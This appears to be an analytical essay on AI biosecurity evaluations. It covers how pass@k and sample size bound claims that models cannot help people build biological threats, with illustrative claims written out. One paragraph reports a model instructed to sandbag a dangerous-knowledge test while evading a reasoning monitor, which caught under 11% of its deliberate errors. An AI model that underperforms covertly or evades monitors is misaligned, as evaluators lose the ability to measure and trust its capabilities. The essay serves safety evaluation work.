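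A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would score 10% under the first rule and about 81% under the second. Both rules can be reasonable, because the first fits an attacker who has to stay unnoticed and the second fits one who can keep trying. The second is also more realistic in cybersecurity than in biology, since an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked. The Future of Life Institute's comparison shows a similar pattern in 2025, when Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12 for hacking challenges. Biology evaluators could explain their choice of k in the same way, by describing how many attempts the user can make and whether the user can tell which ones worked.

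### A dispute about an earlier claim

In 2024 OpenAI concluded that its o1-preview model could not give novices meaningfully better help in creating a biological threat, because the model could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence about those skills. Righetti argued that such tests support the claim only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them.

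On ProtocolQA, the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about the same as experts with internet access (79%). On the tacit knowledge test, a nearly finished version scored 69%, but OpenAI published no expert score. The model clearly trailed experts only on questions about molecular cloning, scoring 39% to their 60%. Righetti thought those questions could be harder than some of the work a novice would need to do. The experts had also split each problem into smaller ones and used specialized software, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without such software.

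Righetti also compared results from an earlier test with long written answers. Novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, but OpenAI later reported a score of about zero for GPT-4o alone. Righetti acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading. If the results are comparable, these novices scored far higher working with the model than the model did alone with its first answer. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on several tests.

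OpenAI does not seem to have replied to Righetti publicly, but its later tests address some of the objections. It replaced ProtocolQA's multiple-choice options with short answers, tested 19 PhD scientists on the new version, and set an expert threshold for tacit knowledge. It also stopped claiming that its strongest models are below the novice level. The scores OpenAI published in 2024 were not enough to establish its conclusion that year, but the conclusion may still have been correct, since the novices in Hong's trial were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks with newer models than without them.

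### Should a test allow more answers than the user could use?

Caution is one reason to test at a larger k. Researchers have not measured t and f for novices reading protocols, so an evaluator who assumes that novices cannot choose among samples at all might be wrong. If a developer underestimates a model, people could be harmed before anyone notices the mistake, whereas overestimating it mainly inconveniences legitimate users, at least at first.

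A larger k also leaves a margin for better tools. OpenAI cautions that its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or new software could improve its results. When p is small, pass@10 is nearly ten times p. If a developer keeps pass@10 below its limit, later tools could therefore make single answers almost ten times as reliable before p reaches the limit. This margin matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw after release.

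The need for early warning is more an argument for a large n than for reporting pass@100. Suppose that p rises from 0.1% to 1% between two models. Pass@100 rises from 10% to 63%, but an evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 100 questions would notice the change anyway, because the number of correct answers would rise from about 10 to about 100. Pass@100 also shows how many different questions the model can sometimes answer, which could be useful if later training makes occasional successes reliable.

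The main objection to a large k is that the result may not describe any actual user, so a developer could restrict a useful model for little gain in safety. Larger budgets also make models reach the maximum score on a test sooner. OpenAI already thinks two of its four High tests may no longer distinguish between models, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of its knowledge tests. Raising k on these tests would add very little information.

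When k is large, readers may also be unable to tell what the evaluator is worried about. It could be an AI reviewer, a persistent user, better software or uncertainty about novices.

These arguments favour publishing two figures, as OpenAI does with refusals. The first would use a budget realistic for the named user, and the inability claim would refer to this figure. The second would use a larger budget to show how much margin the claim has.

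### Why a small k still needs a large n

Suppose an evaluator draws n answers to one task and all of them are wrong. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability equals 5% when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

Three hundred wrong answers therefore support the claim that p is below 1%. If p is 1%, a user who draws ten answers still has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Twenty wrong answers show only that p is below 14%, which is weak evidence even for a user who asks once. The table shows how many answers an evaluator must draw, with none correct, to claim that a user's chance of getting at least one correct answer is below 5%.

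| User's budget (k) | Highest p allowed | Wrong answers needed, with none correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |

A single correct answer in 300 weakens the claim by raising the upper limit on p from 1% to about 1.6%.

Refusals do not count as wrong answers here. If the model refused 100 of the 300 requests, the evaluator has only 200 informative answers, and the limit is 1.5%. This is why OpenAI also tests *helpful-only* models, which it has not trained to refuse, when a Critical test covers a sensitive area.

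The bound also depends on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The model was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance.

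Three hundred failures at one protocol also reveal little about p for another. Asking 300 different questions once each limits only the average p for questions of that kind. If the model always solved three such questions in a thousand and never solved the others, it would still get all 300 wrong 41% of the time. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that p is below 1% on every one of ten tasks needs about 530 wrong answers per task, because each extra task adds another chance for a bound to be wrong.

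An evaluator who uses only one test may think two models are nearly equal when another test of similar skills would show a larger gap. Igor Ivanov, who created BioLP-bench, pointed out that GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48%. On BioLP-bench, which also concerns faulty protocols, GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7%.

The number of tasks matters as well as the number of answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Even if a model judged all 21 correctly, its error rate on similar experiments could be as high as 13%.

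### Two claims written out in full

Developers also have to specify which model version and settings a claim covers. In August 2026 OpenAI was using two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, one in ChatGPT and an older one in its coding tools, and distinguished them by month. It ran capability tests on the newer version at maximum reasoning effort and safety tests at the lowest settings. In 2025 it did not repeat its safety evaluations for the GPT-5 setting that used parallel computing, because it considered the standard version's results strong proxies. That assumption is more plausible for refusals than for the ability to solve hard problems.

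Safeguards can also change just before release. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external filters off, refused 2.1% of requests on one misuse test. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

The two claims below are illustrations with invented models, tasks and results.

> **Illustration for a novice.** A person with at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience has less than a 4% chance of obtaining a correct protocol for Task A from Model X, version 1.0 (95% confidence). The developer assumes that this person cannot judge protocols by reading them, so the person has the model write ten drafts and choose one. The person has time to try four chosen protocols (k = 4) and can test whether each attempt worked. The developer ran the drafting and choosing procedure 300 times (n = 300), using a helpful-only version of the model at the highest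 reasoning setting with web search. Experts found a fatal mistake in every chosen protocol. The claim expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or its tools, or if a better way for novices to choose becomes available.

> **Illustration for an expert with a laboratory.** Specialists rarely complete Task B with the internet alone. If a specialist draws 50 protocols for it from Model X, version 1.0 (k = 50), the chance that any of them is correct is below 10%, at 95% confidence. The developer assumes that the specialist would find any correct protocol by reading the drafts and testing the promising ones alongside controls. The developer drew 1,500 protocols (n = 1,500) from a helpful-only version at the highest reasoning setting with web search, and experts found a fatal mistake in every one. The claim expires after three months, or sooner if the developer changes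 the model or its tools, or if a specialist succeeds by correcting one of the model's drafts.

In the novice claim, 300 failures put p below 1%. If p were 1%, four tries would give a 3.9% chance of at least one correct protocol. Choosing from ten drafts counts as one try toward k, because the developer tested the whole procedure. The claim covers only getting a correct protocol, and the chance of also carrying it out would be lower.

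The expert claim needs five times as many graded protocols and still supports a weaker conclusion. Grading them at half an hour each would take 750 hours. The claim also doesn't cover experts correcting a draft or telling the model why an attempt failed, which they would probably do in practice. To cover that, the developer would need a trial in which experts work with the model, and such trials are small. If ten experts all failed, the developer could be 95% confident only that the success rate for similar experts is below 26%.
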